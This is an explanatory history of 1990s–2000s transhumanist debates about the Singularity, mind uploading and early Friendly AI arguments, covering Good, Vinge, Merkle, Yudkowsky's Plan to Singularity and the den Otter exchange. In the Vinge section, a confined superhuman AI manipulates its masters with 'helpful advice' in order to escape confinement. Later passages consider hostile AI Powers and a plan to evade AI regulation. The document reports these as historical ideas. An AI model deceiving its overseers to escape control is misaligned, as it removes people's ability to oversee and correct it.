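# Early arguments for Friendly AI in the transhumanist debates about uploading and the Singularity

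## The Extropians, the Singularity and mind uploading in the 1990s

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose design makes it benefit humanity and keep doing so as it rewrites itself. The idea developed between 1996 and 2008 among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, including death. Most of them met on the Extropians e-mail list, where they argued about the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change that follows. They disagreed about how it would arrive and whether people would survive it. Some hoped to copy human minds into computers before anyone built a superhuman machine, while others trusted the general advance of technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing on the subject as a teenager, came to believe that survival depended on how people designed the first self-improving AI, and he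 wrote most of the early case for that view. Researchers now work on much the same problem under the name AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

People who posted in these debates seldom explained the basics. They assumed readers knew a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, a 1993 paper by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and a small literature on copying brains.

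### The Extropians and their list

Max More, an English philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles, founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with T. O. Morrow, another graduate student. In *The Extropian Creed*, a portrait of the movement, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes that they printed 50 copies of the first issue and that the Extropian e-mail list began in 1991. More and Morrow set up the Extropy Institute in 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at its first conference in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans, according to James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*.

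*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy, the reverse of entropy, as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". Extropians wanted to increase it. They thought it absurd to accept a natural limit to lifespan and regarded humanity as a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence. For dangerous technologies, More favoured careful development but refused to "stifle evolutionary advancement". He was a libertarian who wrote that no group of experts could understand and control an economy made up of people like themselves. That conviction made Extropians hard to persuade when others later proposed putting one superintelligence in charge of the rules.

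The movement was tiny. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paying members and another 500 people on the mailing list. He met programmers, philosophy graduates and researchers, several of whom had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of a body or head after death in the hope that later medicine can revive the person. McClellan found them comic, but he noticed that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

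At first only members and other paying subscribers could use the list, and most of them knew each other in person. Around 1995 the institute dropped the fee and strangers joined. Burch (1998) explained this change in *META*, where he announced new rules against insults and flame wars, with expulsion as the penalty. In June 1999 another message headed *META* still proposed shutting the list down and replacing it, because it lacked the quality and civility that the message's author wanted for the institute. In 2001 Yudkowsky opened his own list, SL4, for people who already took the Singularity seriously. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale for ranking how strange a future a person can discuss calmly.

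Several people besides Yudkowsky recur in the debates:

- Robin Hanson, an economist, applied ordinary economics to extraordinary technologies. His *If Uploads Come First* (1994) concerned what copied minds would do to wages, and in 1998 he collected criticisms of Vinge's paper.
- den Otter, who posted under that name alone, wanted to become superhuman himself before anybody's machine did.
- Eugene Leitl, a chemist, doubted that anyone could keep a self-improving AI friendly, and wanted AI research held back.
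- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, studied the ways in which humanity might go extinct, and whether a single agency might one day make the world's highest decisions.
- Goertzel was trying to build a general AI, and expected to learn more about its values from experiment than from theory worked out beforehand.
- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, forecast the future from exponential trends in computing. He stood outside the list, but its members argued with his books.

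### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument for a sudden rise in machine intelligence is older than the Extropians. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control, and in 1959 Good described a mechanism for this sudden rise (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The most quoted version comes from Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963.

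Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain in the passage how to make the machine docile. In his opening sentence, he claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

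The argument does not fully support its conclusion, because it leaves out how long each round of redesign takes. Good's premises allow the rounds to become either shorter or longer. If the first takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the endless series fits into two years. But if each round takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements go first, the tenth alone takes 512 years.

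Transhumanists distinguished between hard and soft takeoffs. In a hard takeoff, intelligence rises from roughly human to far superhuman within hours to months, too fast for others to react. In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades, so other people and machines can adjust. Transhumanists also discussed a seed AI, which starts below human level, unlike Good's machine, but can repeatedly improve its own design. If a seed AI is possible, a small group of programmers might start the process without first matching a human mind. The Extropians called a mind far beyond human level a Power, a word they took from Vinge's fiction.

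### Vinge's paper of 1993

Vinge read his paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 and published a slightly different version in a magazine that winter. The symposium text, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), opens by predicting that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. So that nobody could accuse him of moving the deadline, Vinge added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

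In the magazine version of *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up". Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend on hardware, and the steady progress of hardware was Vinge's main reason for predicting superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

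Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. At a 1992 workshop, some participants estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which could leave the computers short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s without producing superhuman intelligence.

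Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. In his view, every advance in automation brings a military, economic or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else develops it first. He also rejected the view of Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), that people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Sooner or later, Vinge argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

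Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed only "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity, in his view, would differ in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

The other kind of confinement builds rules into the mind itself, like the laws against harming people in Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. Vinge objected that any rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the dangerous models. This passage bears more directly on Friendly AI than any other in the paper, but it is thinly argued. Vinge offered the loss of ability as an opinion, without a mechanism. He also treated safety as a restraint on a mind that would otherwise act unsafely, and did not consider in that passage whether a mind might have no wish to do so.

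Vinge thought people could control only the initial conditions of the Singularity and, as with starting an avalanche, might not know which nudge was the right one. He suggested taking intelligence amplification seriously. He used the term for everything on the human side of the contrast with AI, from better interfaces to the Internet as a whole. On the Extropians list, it came to mean making existing human minds smarter with drugs, surgery, implants or interfaces, without copying them into a computer.

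### How uploading was supposed to work

Uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer, is not among Vinge's four routes. It assumes that a mind is related to a brain as a program is to the machine that runs it. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, said that most philosophers of consciousness and most AI researchers now supported this view. If this view is right, another machine could run the same program.

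Uploading proposals described two ways to get the mind's program out of the brain, and *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) still divides the subject the same way. One was to scan the brain and load the result into a computer. The scan in these proposals was destructive, because technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice.

The other is gradual replacement. In Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain of a conscious patient. It measures the first few millimetres of tissue and writes a program that simulates them. The patient holds a button, and while he presses it, electrodes let the simulation override the real tissue. Once repeated presses satisfy him that he feels no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the idle tissue and moves down to the next layer.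 At the end the skull is empty and the mind is running in the computer. In a variant, microscopic machines inside the brain replace neurons one at a time.

Uploading attracted the Extropians because it offered personal survival. *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993) introduced the idea to readers of *Omni* magazine through a patient whose doctor has just given him six months to live. One Extropian told McClellan that he looked forward to having multiple bodies and multiple copies of himself. Max More liked his own body but expected people to want new ones. Uploading also suited cryonics, since a well-preserved brain could be scanned even if it was no longer alive.

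Moravec held that the patient would survive because a person is a pattern, which can move to new material as a message can move from a screen to a page. Critics answered that a copied message is still a copy, and that the surgeon would have made a convincing duplicate and killed the original. Pressing Moravec's button cannot settle the dispute, because the simulation sends the remaining tissue exactly the signals that the lost tissue would have sent, and the patient would report no difference whichever view was right.

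For the difficulty of the scan there were at least numbers. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, worked them out in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), a report for Xerox on mapping every connection in a human brain with modest improvements to existing electron microscopes. He would cut the brain into about 70,000 slices, each a thousandth of a millimetre (one micron) thick. The finest nerve fibres are a tenth of a micron across, and to see their outlines he wanted a resolution ten times finer than that. The rest is multiplication:

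- A brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres contains about 1.3 × 10²¹ cubes of the required size.
- Each cube needs about 48,000 electrons. A reading accurate to one part in 128 takes 128², or roughly 16,000, and reconstructing the inside of a slice from many angles triples the dose.
- That makes 6.2 × 10²⁵ electrons, which over three years is a steady current of a tenth of an ampere. One microscope of the time could supply a thousandth of it.

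The job would need 1,000 microscopes for three years, at half a million dollars each. Merkle estimated that the whole project, including slicing, electronics and storage, would cost less than one billion dollars within ten to twenty years, which was less than it had cost to send a man to the moon.

Merkle estimated the work of collecting images carefully, but his treatment of analysing them was much weaker. Nobody had yet written software that could trace nerve cells through such images unaided. Merkle was optimistic about it, but he admitted that humans' ability to do the tracing did not show whether computers would need a few years or a few centuries to match them. The largest complete nervous system he could cite was that of a nematode worm, with 338 cells, which people had traced by eye. A working model also needs the strength and electrical behaviour of each connection, which a wiring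 diagram does not include. For much of that information, he was counting on stains that chemists had yet to develop.

### Person or program

Merkle still had a reason to start from the brain. AI researchers could not say whether they were close to success, and he quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, who thought the process might take 500 years or be just around the corner. The brain was already a working solution, and studying it might be faster than finding another. Vinge argued for amplifying human intelligence on similar grounds, writing that in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". A copied or amplified person would also start out with human motives, which nobody could guarantee for a machine.

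Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer, but he concluded that parts of it were "a little scary". He worried that smarter individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", since humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly. A creature built from scratch, he wrote, might turn out more benign than one descended from "fang and talon". Moravec doubted that uploads could stay human. He argued that a human mind with a simulated body would be slow and clumsy among AIs made for life inside computers, and that to keep up it would replace its own parts with better ones until it was much like them.

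By the mid-1990s, an Extropian could find respectable reasons in the mailing list's usual reading for wanting either uploads or AI to come first. Whether the first smarter-than-human intelligence should begin as a person or as a program was a practical question for people who expected to be alive when it arrived and meant to stay alive afterwards.

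## The case for hurrying: Yudkowsky's essay of 1996 and his plan of 2000

Yudkowsky at first argued that how soon the Singularity was reached mattered more than who reached it. On 18 November 1996, in a message headed *Sites*, he told the Extropians list that he had put two essays on the web (Yudkowsky, 1996). He described one, "Staring into the Singularity", as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible a mind smarter than ours would be. He thought it futile to discuss what life would be like afterwards. In the meantime people could adopt an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity "as fast as possible". The other essay, "Algernon's Law", was a guide to enhancing human intelligence with existing technology, so he had apparently not yet decided that AI was the only route worth taking.

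This made him an accelerationist, someone who wants a powerful technology to arrive sooner. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky traced his conversion to a library copy of a Vinge story collection. He read Vinge's remark that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down, knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life, and published "Staring into the Singularity" a few months later. By 1998 he thought he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong.

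### Why the Powers would be ethical

There is little point in hurrying towards the Singularity if the outcome will be bad. In December 1996 a list member who posted as Twirlip asked how Yudkowsky could be so sure of himself. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) answered that his claim "the Powers will be ethical" might sound like worship but rested on a theory of how minds handle goals.

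On this theory, most goals are subgoals, which a mind wants only because they serve another goal. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow his nose, and blows his nose to stop an itch. Such goals are worth questioning, because a person with a tissue in reach has no need to cross the room. The questioning ends at wants that come from evolution or upbringing, and Yudkowsky thought the ones from evolution had no justification. He expected a Power to question them automatically and to look for a goal that justifies itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life, compared it to a First Cause, and inferred that it would be the same for every mind. A Power that had not yet found it would make finding it an interim goal, as he had.

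Yudkowsky's advice to programmers was close to the opposite of Friendly AI. He advised against building Asimov's laws into a mind, because such laws could backfire badly. If human lives have objective meaning, he argued, the Powers would know it. If they have none, he wrote, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether people ended up as spare atoms.

The tissue example does not support the whole argument. A mind has a good reason to check its subgoals, since a bad subgoal wastes effort that could have gone to the final goal. That reason does not apply to the final goal itself, so a very intelligent machine could check every step of its plans and never ask whether its final goal was justified. Yudkowsky also made his conclusion depend on whether a newly discovered goal could override built-in ones, and he gave no reason in the message to think that it could.

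Yudkowsky abandoned this view of morality some years later, but by September 1998 it had already stopped reassuring him. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart, since simple efficiency might require it. He wanted the Singularity as much as before. He wrote that every earlier generation had died and that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years. Some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so he saw no reason to put the choice off. He said that his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities in question varied between 0% and 90%.

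So by 1998 Yudkowsky's case for hurrying rested on the Singularity being worth more than people, and it held even if they did not survive. That must have been hard to argue on a list where people signed up for cryonics.

### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky's growth argument begins with a question at the top of *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a late version of the essay: if computers get twice as fast every two years, what happens once AIs running on those computers do the research? Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the answer from the 1996 version and credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with the same argument in 1985.

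Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of research. Once AIs of human ability do that research, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast as well. The next doubling still takes two years of thinking, but the AIs get through it in one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings the computers are 2ⁿ times as fast and 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. Ten doublings make them about a thousand times as fast and leave 34 hours of the four years. Twenty make them about a million times as fast and leave two minutes. Chalmers points out that physics rules out the infinite speed at the end of the series, but that human brains are probably far from the physical limits, so a process that stopped well short of infinity could still far surpass us.

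The four years depend on each doubling taking the same amount of research as the last. Suppose instead that each takes *c* times as much, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The calendar time for each doubling is then *c*/2 times the time for the one before, and the whole series adds up to 4/(2 − *c*) years:

- With *c* = 1, which is Yudkowsky's case, the total is 4 years.
- With *c* = 1.5 it is 8 years.
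- With *c* = 1.9 it is 40 years.
- With *c* = 2 there is no explosion. Every doubling takes two years for ever, as it did when humans did the research.

If *c* is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Judging whether the argument works requires an estimate of *c* and a reason to think that research time is the only thing limiting how fast computers improve.

Chalmers also distinguishes this speed explosion from Good's intelligence explosion. In principle either could happen without the other, although each would help the other.

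### The exchange of September 1998

Hanson ran a discussion of Vinge's Singularity on the Extropians list from 6 to 19 September 1998. He had found that many people expected some large, fast change but few agreed on what it was, and that no single version got enough criticism for the debate to progress, so he wanted everyone to stick to Vinge's. But on 18 September he called the passage about doubling speeds in Yudkowsky's essay the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

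Hanson took the argument to mean that hardware improves faster when more computation goes into improving it, and asked whose computation counted. If all of humanity's did, history contradicted the argument, because population had grown for a long time while computer hardware did not improve, and had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in doubling times. If only hardware researchers' did, doubling times had still not shortened in proportion to the number of researchers over the past half century, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that a crowd of computer researchers in 1700 would have sped up progress much, or that twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

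Earlier in the discussion he had made a similar point against Vinge. He argued that economic growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that growth had then hardly changed when processors became far faster within a century.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and he gave it up as a forecast. He wrote that nothing justified an endless series of doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought the passage understated the case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought. His stated reason for believing that the Singularity would happen was "Because I, personally, think I can do it." Given as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought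 he could build an AI with transhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

Nobody else could check that. But Hanson's objection is also weaker than it looks, because his figures concern more researchers and the essay concerns faster ones. A hundred researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, while a single researcher running a hundred times as fast does neither. His observation can also supply a rough value for *c*. If the doubling time stays at two years while the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, each doubling takes about 1.21 times as much work as the last. With that value, the formula gives an explosion that takes about five years instead of four. The increasing work would prevent the explosion only if the research workforce had needed to double every two years to keep progress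 steady.

The better objection is that research needs more than thought. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still waits just as long for a factory to make a test chip. If each doubling of speed includes a month of waiting, speeds can double at most once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth and never reaches infinity in a finite time. At that rate, speeds would still rise about a thousandfold in ten months.

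Yudkowsky later moved some way towards this view. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he considered what would happen to the eighteen-month doubling time if Intel's engineers had much faster or much slower computers. He guessed that it would become seventeen months with faster computers or nineteen with slower ones, because as far as he knew computing power was not what limited their research. The example concerns the engineers' computers, so it does not directly refute a claim about faster engineers, but it does show how little one input may matter when others limit progress.

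Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, argued in 1998 that the feedback loop already existed. Engineers had long used each generation of chips to design the next, and the result had been steady exponential growth. He saw no reason why it should turn explosive. One possible reason is that machines could take over all of the work, which would allow the rounds to keep getting shorter. As long as people do an essential part of it, they set a minimum time for each round, however fast their computers become. If computers did half the work and became able to do it instantly, the doubling time would halve once and then stop falling.

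Max More raised a different doubt. He expected human-level AI at some point, but did not see why it should immediately lead to something drastically smarter. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, and answered with a more careful model. It relates an AI's intelligence to its power (the raw computing it has available) and its efficiency (how much intelligence it gets out of that computing). Power hardly changes in the short run, but a more intelligent AI can improve its own code, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent again.

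The outcome depends on the size of each gain relative to the one before. If each gain leads to another half as large, an initial gain of 1 adds up to 2 and the AI gets stuck at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process sustains itself, starting at what he called the Transcend Point. He expected an AI to stay stuck below human level until it understood its own architecture, and then to quickly surpass people. He attached "no great force" to the claim that this would be the last bottleneck, and described it as a guess.

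Yudkowsky also gave the best argument for More's side, which is that all humans have much the same level of intelligence, so minds in general may get stuck there. He answered that people have never been able to redesign their own brains. A lower-level process wires each brain according to plans in the genes, without using human intelligence. We can therefore infer little about a mind that can rewrite itself from the level where humans cluster. This answer removes one reason to expect a halt at human level, but it doesn't establish how large the successive gains would be. Yudkowsky thought that if an AI did get stuck at human level, it could stay there for ten years at most.

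Vinge replied to the list on 16 September. Hanson had understood him to reject uploading, which Bostrom had proposed as a route to the Singularity, but Vinge said he had not rejected it. He thought uploading had "a special virtue", because it avoids most people's arguments that superhuman intelligence is impossible. In its most conservative form, it would produce only weak superhumanity, meaning faster human minds, but these would still be superhuman to outsiders. Uploading was not among the four outcomes he named when he ranked the possibilities. He put a very hard takeoff in finely distributed computer systems first, and no Singularity second, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

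Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about speed.

### Nanotechnology as the deadline

Yudkowsky (1999) set out a programme of work for hastening the Singularity in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he revised in 2000. He said the plan was meant to change the future, not to predict it. In 1996 he had wanted the Singularity soon because he thought it would be good, but now he wanted it soon because he thought everyone would probably die without it.

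Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology of the kind Drexler had described. He thought a war fought with it was far more likely, and would be far more deadly, than the familiar danger of "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves and consume everything around them. He expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could, keep the technology from everyone else, and use it immediately for blackmail or attack. People inside and outside these organisations would try to hack into the systems or seize control. He argued that nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons that had helped to prevent a nuclear war. He thought most people on Earth would probably be casualties, and that there was a significant chance nobody would survive.

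Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture the specific steps. He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take. He still wrote that he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened.

He concluded from this that people could not "afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity they got. He defined his goal as at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and he wanted it before the weapons arrived.

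To find the deadline he used what he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity": the year a technology would arrive at the present pace if no other breakthrough came first. For nanotechnology he started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted Drexler as predicting 2015. He adjusted this for other experts' guesses and recent news, and got a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. After more reports of breakthroughs and investment he moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. These were the dates that mattered most to the plan:

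| Technology | CRNS date | Years after nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | about 2010 | 0 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Uploading | 2040 | 30 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 | 50 |

On these dates, nanotechnology would arrive ten years before AI and thirty years before uploading unless somebody sped one of them up. Yudkowsky also thought AI would be easier to speed up, because money and programmers could help, whereas uploading needed technologies that were considerably harder to hurry. Merkle's proposal for scanning a single brain had called for a thousand electron microscopes.

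A supporter of uploading could reply that nanotechnology would make it much easier, since tiny machines could record the brain from inside. The dates don't account for this, because each assumes that none of the other technologies has arrived. Yudkowsky gave an answer when he discussed emergency ways to boost human brains. He expected weapons that work in the open air to come first, because machines that work safely inside a living body are far more advanced.

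His dates for intelligence amplification are harder to reconcile with the plan. He expected adults re-engineered for greater rationality by 2015 and headbands linking brains to computers by 2020. On dates alone, amplification looked at least as promising as AI. His preference for AI therefore had to rest on AI being easier to accelerate, and he did not estimate how much easier.

Yudkowsky also answered people who wanted uploads first because uploads would start with human motives. Den Otter was defending a more personal form of this position on the list. Yudkowsky doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started out as a baby human or a baby AI. Even if human-born minds were nicer, he argued, sabotaging AI research to help uploading would be a mistake, because infighting would make both AI and uploading less likely and a nanotechnological war more likely.

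### From plan to institute

The plan's target was a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, so he proposed an open-source core that volunteers anywhere could improve, as they had improved the Linux operating system. Companies would use the early versions to write and debug software more cheaply. Their profits would support an AI industry, which would supply the programmers and hardware for a seed AI. Finally, his group would run the "Last Program" on rented supercomputers.

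Yudkowsky pointed to Eurisko as a working example. This program, by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had done well at everything from game-playing to circuit design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt anyone had made to design a mind, and found that "oddly comforting" because it meant there was no long history of failure. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had once joked that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Yudkowsky hoped that another 0.3 Manhattan Projects and one Drexler would be enough, and aspired to be the Drexler. He estimated that the work would need about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years.

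Yudkowsky also planned for failure. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted space stations where some people could survive and a seed AI designed in advance for the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. Their computing power was meant to make up for what the program lacked in intelligence.

The public had little say in the plan. Yudkowsky thought it safest if nobody outside a technology-loving minority heard of the Singularity or believed in it, though he doubted that this would last. He wanted supporters to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed, and he noted that certain laws might force the open-source project to move to Australia or China. Some people who now share his worries about AI object to this part of his past. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, a 2026 interview with Shapira, Elmore, who runs the campaign group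 PauseAI US, said that Yudkowsky had never reflected on whether it was acceptable to try to "usurp the entire world" by making the Singularity. Shapira thought he would probably have involved more people as the work progressed. The plan gives Elmore's complaint some support, since in it Yudkowsky treated public opinion mainly as a source of help or obstruction.

The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky had proposed to carry out the plan, was founded in July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had been very reluctant to found it himself, since he saw his job as building the AI and thought other people's personalities were better suited to running an organisation. In a note added to the plan, he wrote that the institute's creation had made much of the document obsolete. He now believed that a small private team might build a seed AI with far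 fewer resources, so the AI industry might be unnecessary and the institute did not currently plan to work in the open. The original plan remained as a fallback. The change made 2010 look more reachable, and it also meant that a handful of people would design the AI on which everything else depended.

### The decision rule

Yudkowsky explained in an appendix how he thought people should choose between futures. They should list the possible outcomes of each action, multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, and add up the results. The action with the highest total wins. This is ordinary expected value. His example had two actions:

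| | Nanotechnological war | Singularity | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

The last column is what remains after his two figures. He did not assign values to the outcomes, so the example has no winner until somebody does. Let a Singularity be worth 1, let anything else be worth 0, and call the value of the war *w*. Then:

- Action 1 is worth 0.50 + 0.30*w*.
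- Action 2 is worth 0.45 + 0.20*w*.

Compared with action 1, action 2 lowers the probability of a Singularity by 5 percentage points and the probability of war by 10. It is the better choice only if *w* is below −0.5, meaning that the war is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good, measured from an ordinary future. If *w* is −1, the expected value is 0.20 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. Someone who cares only about reaching a Singularity, and so values the war at 0 like any other failure, should choose action 1.

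Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence survived in the Solar System, there would be a Singularity sooner or later. On that view, a world that has had neither a war nor a Singularity still has a chance of one, so the value of 0 for "anything else" is also too low. If such a world has even odds of reaching a Singularity, it is worth 0.5. Action 1 then scores 0.60 and action 2 scores 0.625, even with the war valued at 0. Action 2, the cautious one, wins because it leaves more futures in which people can try again.

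Yudkowsky did not use the arithmetic himself. He thought that rough quantities, accurate to within a factor of ten, were enough when a choice was clear. If small changes in the assumptions altered the advice, he wrote, the method was wrong for the decision. His own example fails that test, because action 2 would be the better choice for any negative *w* if it had a 50% chance of a Singularity instead of 45%.

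### How the premises held up

Yudkowsky called his dates "best guesses", and most of those that have come due were wrong. By late 2026 nobody had built Drexler's molecular machines or fought a war with them, although Yudkowsky had given a 95% chance that the technology would arrive by 2020. The years 2005 and 2010 passed without a seed AI. His date for uploading, 2040, has not yet come. Chalmers reads the 1996 essay as predicting a Singularity by 2021, and notes that Yudkowsky later marked it obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

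The plan's date for AI was its most reasonable. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) extrapolated from past trends and expected cheap machines with enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. Chalmers warned that such extrapolation was a poor guide, because the main bottleneck was software. No AI had made itself superintelligent by 2020, or by late 2026. But AI has advanced enormously since the plan, while molecular machines and uploading are roughly where they were. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that nanobots, superintelligent AI and uploading were all less likely than people supposed, even a century ahead. So far, his doubts have held up much better for nanobots than for AI.

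The order in which AI and nanotechnology arrived mattered more to the plan than the exact years. Hurrying made sense because nanotechnology was ahead and AI had to overtake it. If AI is ahead anyway, speeding it up only leaves less time to make it safe.

The plan needed a fast takeoff. If a seed AI finished in 2010 had taken another twenty years to become powerful, it could not have stopped a war in 2012. The speed of the takeoff is still in dispute. The philosopher Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, but acknowledges that Chalmers, Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell have defended it and that a minority of AI researchers endorse it.

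Yudkowsky's reasoning was defensible given his beliefs about nanotechnology. If a war is otherwise certain to kill everyone, an AI with only a 20% chance of turning out well is still a good bet. But the argument depends almost entirely on the prediction of such a war, and he said he could not picture the war in detail.

He also counted every Singularity as a success. Suppose that a good outcome is worth 1, that extinction is worth −1 whether weapons or an AI cause it, and that an AI turns out well with probability *q*. A Singularity is then worth *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, which is 0.8 at *q* = 0.9 and 0 at *q* = 0.5. At *q* = 0.5, raising the chance of a Singularity from 50% to 100% adds nothing by itself. Keeping that chance at 50% and raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4. Yudkowsky came closest to considering this when he asked whether human-born minds might be nicer than AI-born ones,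 but he used the question only to argue against sabotage.

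## Upload first or build an AI first? The den Otter debate, 1999–2000

Under Yudkowsky's plan, people would have had to accept almost any superhuman mind, as long as it arrived before nanotechnological weapons did, but den Otter would accept only one that had started out as himself. They argued about this on the Extropians list in March 1999, at length that July and August, briefly in September, and again in March 2000.

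### Any Power but oneself

In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected a nanotechnological war before 2015 and a seed AI only around 2020, so he did not feel free to choose between kinds of Singularity. He asked whether anyone could be certain enough of four things to deliberately avoid an AI-led Singularity: that morality is subjective, that their own morality is correct, that AI Powers would kill people, and that human Powers would be friends.

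Den Otter did not claim the fourth. He answered on 25 March that any Power other than oneself is an unacceptable threat, because no human can predict it and everyone is at its mercy. He wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself". He wanted a refuge in space, perhaps on Mars, where people could sit out a war and continue uploading research. He thought Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology too much and Powers too little, and compared nanotechnology to monkeys with fancy toys and Powers to God.

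Yudkowsky replied the same day that if AI Powers turned out to be hostile, human ones almost certainly would too. Only the first person to transcend would then become a Power. Each of six billion people would start with one chance in six billion, and all of them would have a reason to sabotage the rest, a situation he called a "snake-pit". Even a well-placed contender would have at most one chance in a hundred. If AI Powers were friendly, however, they might upgrade everybody gently. He concluded that den Otter would do better to back AI almost regardless of how likely it was to be friendly.

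Another list member, Michael Lorrey, pointed out that somebody has to upload first. Den Otter proposed that a small group, bound by contract, should pool its money and talent and transcend at the same time. He suspected that good uploading technology would never reach the public, because the Singularity would come almost as soon as a few expensive prototypes appeared in laboratories, so he advised transhumanists to get rich.

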